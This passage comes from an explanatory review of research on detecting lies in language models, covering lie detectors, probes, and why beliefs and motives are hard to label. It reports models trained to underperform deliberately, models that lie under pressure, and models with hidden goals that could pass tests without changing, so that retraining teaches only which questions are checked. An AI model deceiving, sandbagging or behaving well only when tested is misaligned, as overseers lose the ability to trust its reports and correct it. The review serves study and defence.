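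Researchers verified the beliefs with tasks where the belief would matter but nobody asked about it. A model trained to believe that its user was female translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine *allée*. Models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they were trained to believe in 78% of such tasks, compared with 60% for those built on Qwen 3.5 27B. The version of Cywiński and colleagues' model trained to believe its user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Models trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including ones disguised as interview puzzles.

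The detectors based on activations and output probabilities did badly on these models, but a second language model that read the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the belief. To test why the other detectors had done badly, they also used a system prompt to produce the gender secret in a model that had not been fine-tuned. Their follow-up probe then scored 0.85, so its weakness on the fine-tuned models probably came from the fine-tuning rather than from this type of lie. The other two detectors remained near chance.

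Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this work. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must detect the belief. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method already detects, which may exclude the lies that matter most.

### Whether anyone can label real deception

To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. These labels depend on the model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish. Smith and colleagues argue that the resulting lack of reliable examples is the main obstacle to progress.

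We can usually guess what an animal wants and infer what it believes from what it does, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. A person who says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it shows that she doubts her own claim. In conversation, a chatbot produces only text, so there may be no action to check its words against.

Many apparent lies have a simpler explanation than an intent to deceive. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, the user said that a correct answer would help them cause serious harm, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, then often explained that the error was deliberate. That explanation would have defeated any attempt to fool the user, so the wrong letter seems to have been an attempt at refusal within the requested format.

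A prompt can also change the belief itself. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it didn't say otherwise under ordinary questioning, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. But after a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once they told it to stop role-playing. A belief measured in one context therefore may not hold in another. Asking again in the original context doesn't solve the problem, because a model that was lying there might keep lying.

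Hopkins and colleagues ran into these difficulties with about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings. About 25% of the labels changed when another model reviewed them with full information about each case. Models they fine-tuned to detect lies reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, such as two that both involved claims of inability. A detector could do well by learning a setting's surface features instead of detecting deception.

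The most common reply is that a detector could look for statements the model believes are false, instead of trying to label motives. This would cover any lie that takes the form of a false assertion. For many plain facts, researchers have several ways to test whether a model believes them, such as the belief-depth tests that Slocum and colleagues used. Smith and colleagues accept that it is easier to get a model to say something it believes is false than to get it to deceive strategically, but object that researchers still can't be sure what the model believes. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

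The objection is strong against a claim to have detected deceptive intent, but much weaker against a claim that a model has contradicted a simple fact it states and uses everywhere else. Simple facts are only part of the problem, though. EleutherAI, a research group, ran a lie-detection contest and found that most of the lies in it could be checked without understanding anyone's goals. It expects such tests to become less useful as models start making false judgment calls about complicated evidence.

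Another response is to design probes for particular kinds of deception, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends, instead of looking for one signal that all deception shares. On MASK's questions about well-known facts, this raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, which is better than chance but far from reliable. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* is more hopeful about methods that read a model's internals, partly because safety tests can't be trusted if nobody can tell when a model is deceiving the testers.

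Some critics question the distinction between deceiving and role-playing a deceiver. A human actor has a real personality to return to, but it isn't clear that a language model's assistant persona is any more real than its other characters. They argue that the important question for safety is whether the model would drop a harmful role once the stakes became real. That is hard to test without creating a genuinely dangerous situation.

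### Whether the motive matters

Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's falsehoods as lies. This definition suits someone who wants to warn users about false answers, because it is useful to flag a false claim about the Moon landing even if the model was only playing a conspiracy theorist.

Smith and colleagues need to know the cause because it affects which remedy will work. Sycophancy shows up in ordinary tests, so developers can measure it and train it away. A model that deliberately deceives its developers might behave well in those tests, and the training could then appear to succeed without changing the model's goal.

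The model's motive also affects what to expect next. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous action may be hard to tell apart from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more such actions. They also acknowledge the counterargument that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes.

The two positions are compatible if each applies to a different task. A filter that protects users can treat all false statements alike, but an engineer fixing the model needs to distinguish them by cause.

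### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Measurement effect | Reset the cut-off, ask in another format, or retrain the probe with better controls |
| Persona | Change the persona prompt, or train the model to keep to the facts in any role where users rely on them |
| Common belief | Train on accurate answers to questions that attract misconceptions |
| Right answer retrieved but unused | Shorten the prompt, repeat the fact near the question, or have the model write out the steps |
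| Task reframing | State the task plainly and remove misleading examples |
| Probe tracks human belief | Fix the probe and leave the model alone |
| Divergent motivation | Limit what the model can do, find out what training rewarded the falsehoods, then retrain and test in new settings |

A remedy based on the wrong explanation can do harm. Training a truthful model to agree with a probe that tracks popular opinion would teach it popular errors. If developers caught a model with a hidden goal lying and trained it on the true answers to those questions, it might learn only which questions they check. A developer who mistook a bias towards "yes" for scheming could withdraw a useful system when adjusting its threshold for answering "yes" would have been enough.

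General methods for making a model more honest can help somewhat even when the cause of the contradiction is unknown, though neither of the two that Ren and colleagues tested eliminated lying. Adding an instruction to be honest before each pressure prompt raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. Training the models' hidden states to resemble those produced by honest instructions raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

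When training rewards deception, developers can change who gives the rewards. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector while labelling training data to send suspicious answers to more expensive, trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion. This approach depends on the detector, so the doubts about whether detectors work on new kinds of lies apply here too.

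### When causes combine

More than one explanation can be true of the same answer. Suppose an assistant plays a salesman and also has an incentive to mislead. It answers falsely 80% of the time with both, 20% with only the persona, 20% with only the incentive, and 10% with neither. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be

20 + 20 − 10 = 30%

The other 50 percentage points come from combining the persona with the incentive. Removing either one alone would lower the rate from 80% to 20%, so an experimenter who removed only the persona might attribute the problem to role-play, while one who removed only the incentive might attribute it to a motive. Researchers therefore need to test the changes together as well as separately.

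Even a thorough test that finds no motive applies only to the answers and settings it covered. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that claimed to be Hitler in 31% of cases without a system prompt. The rate was 69% when the system prompt told them to be funny when role-playing and 0% when it told them to adopt an unexpected character, so a test using only the last prompt would have missed the problem.

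A model can also be dangerous without lying. Hopkins and colleagues note that it can conceal a lot without saying anything false. Cooney and colleagues think even an honest model could probably have misaligned goals that it isn't aware enough of to report, so they recommend that auditors look for undesired goals directly.
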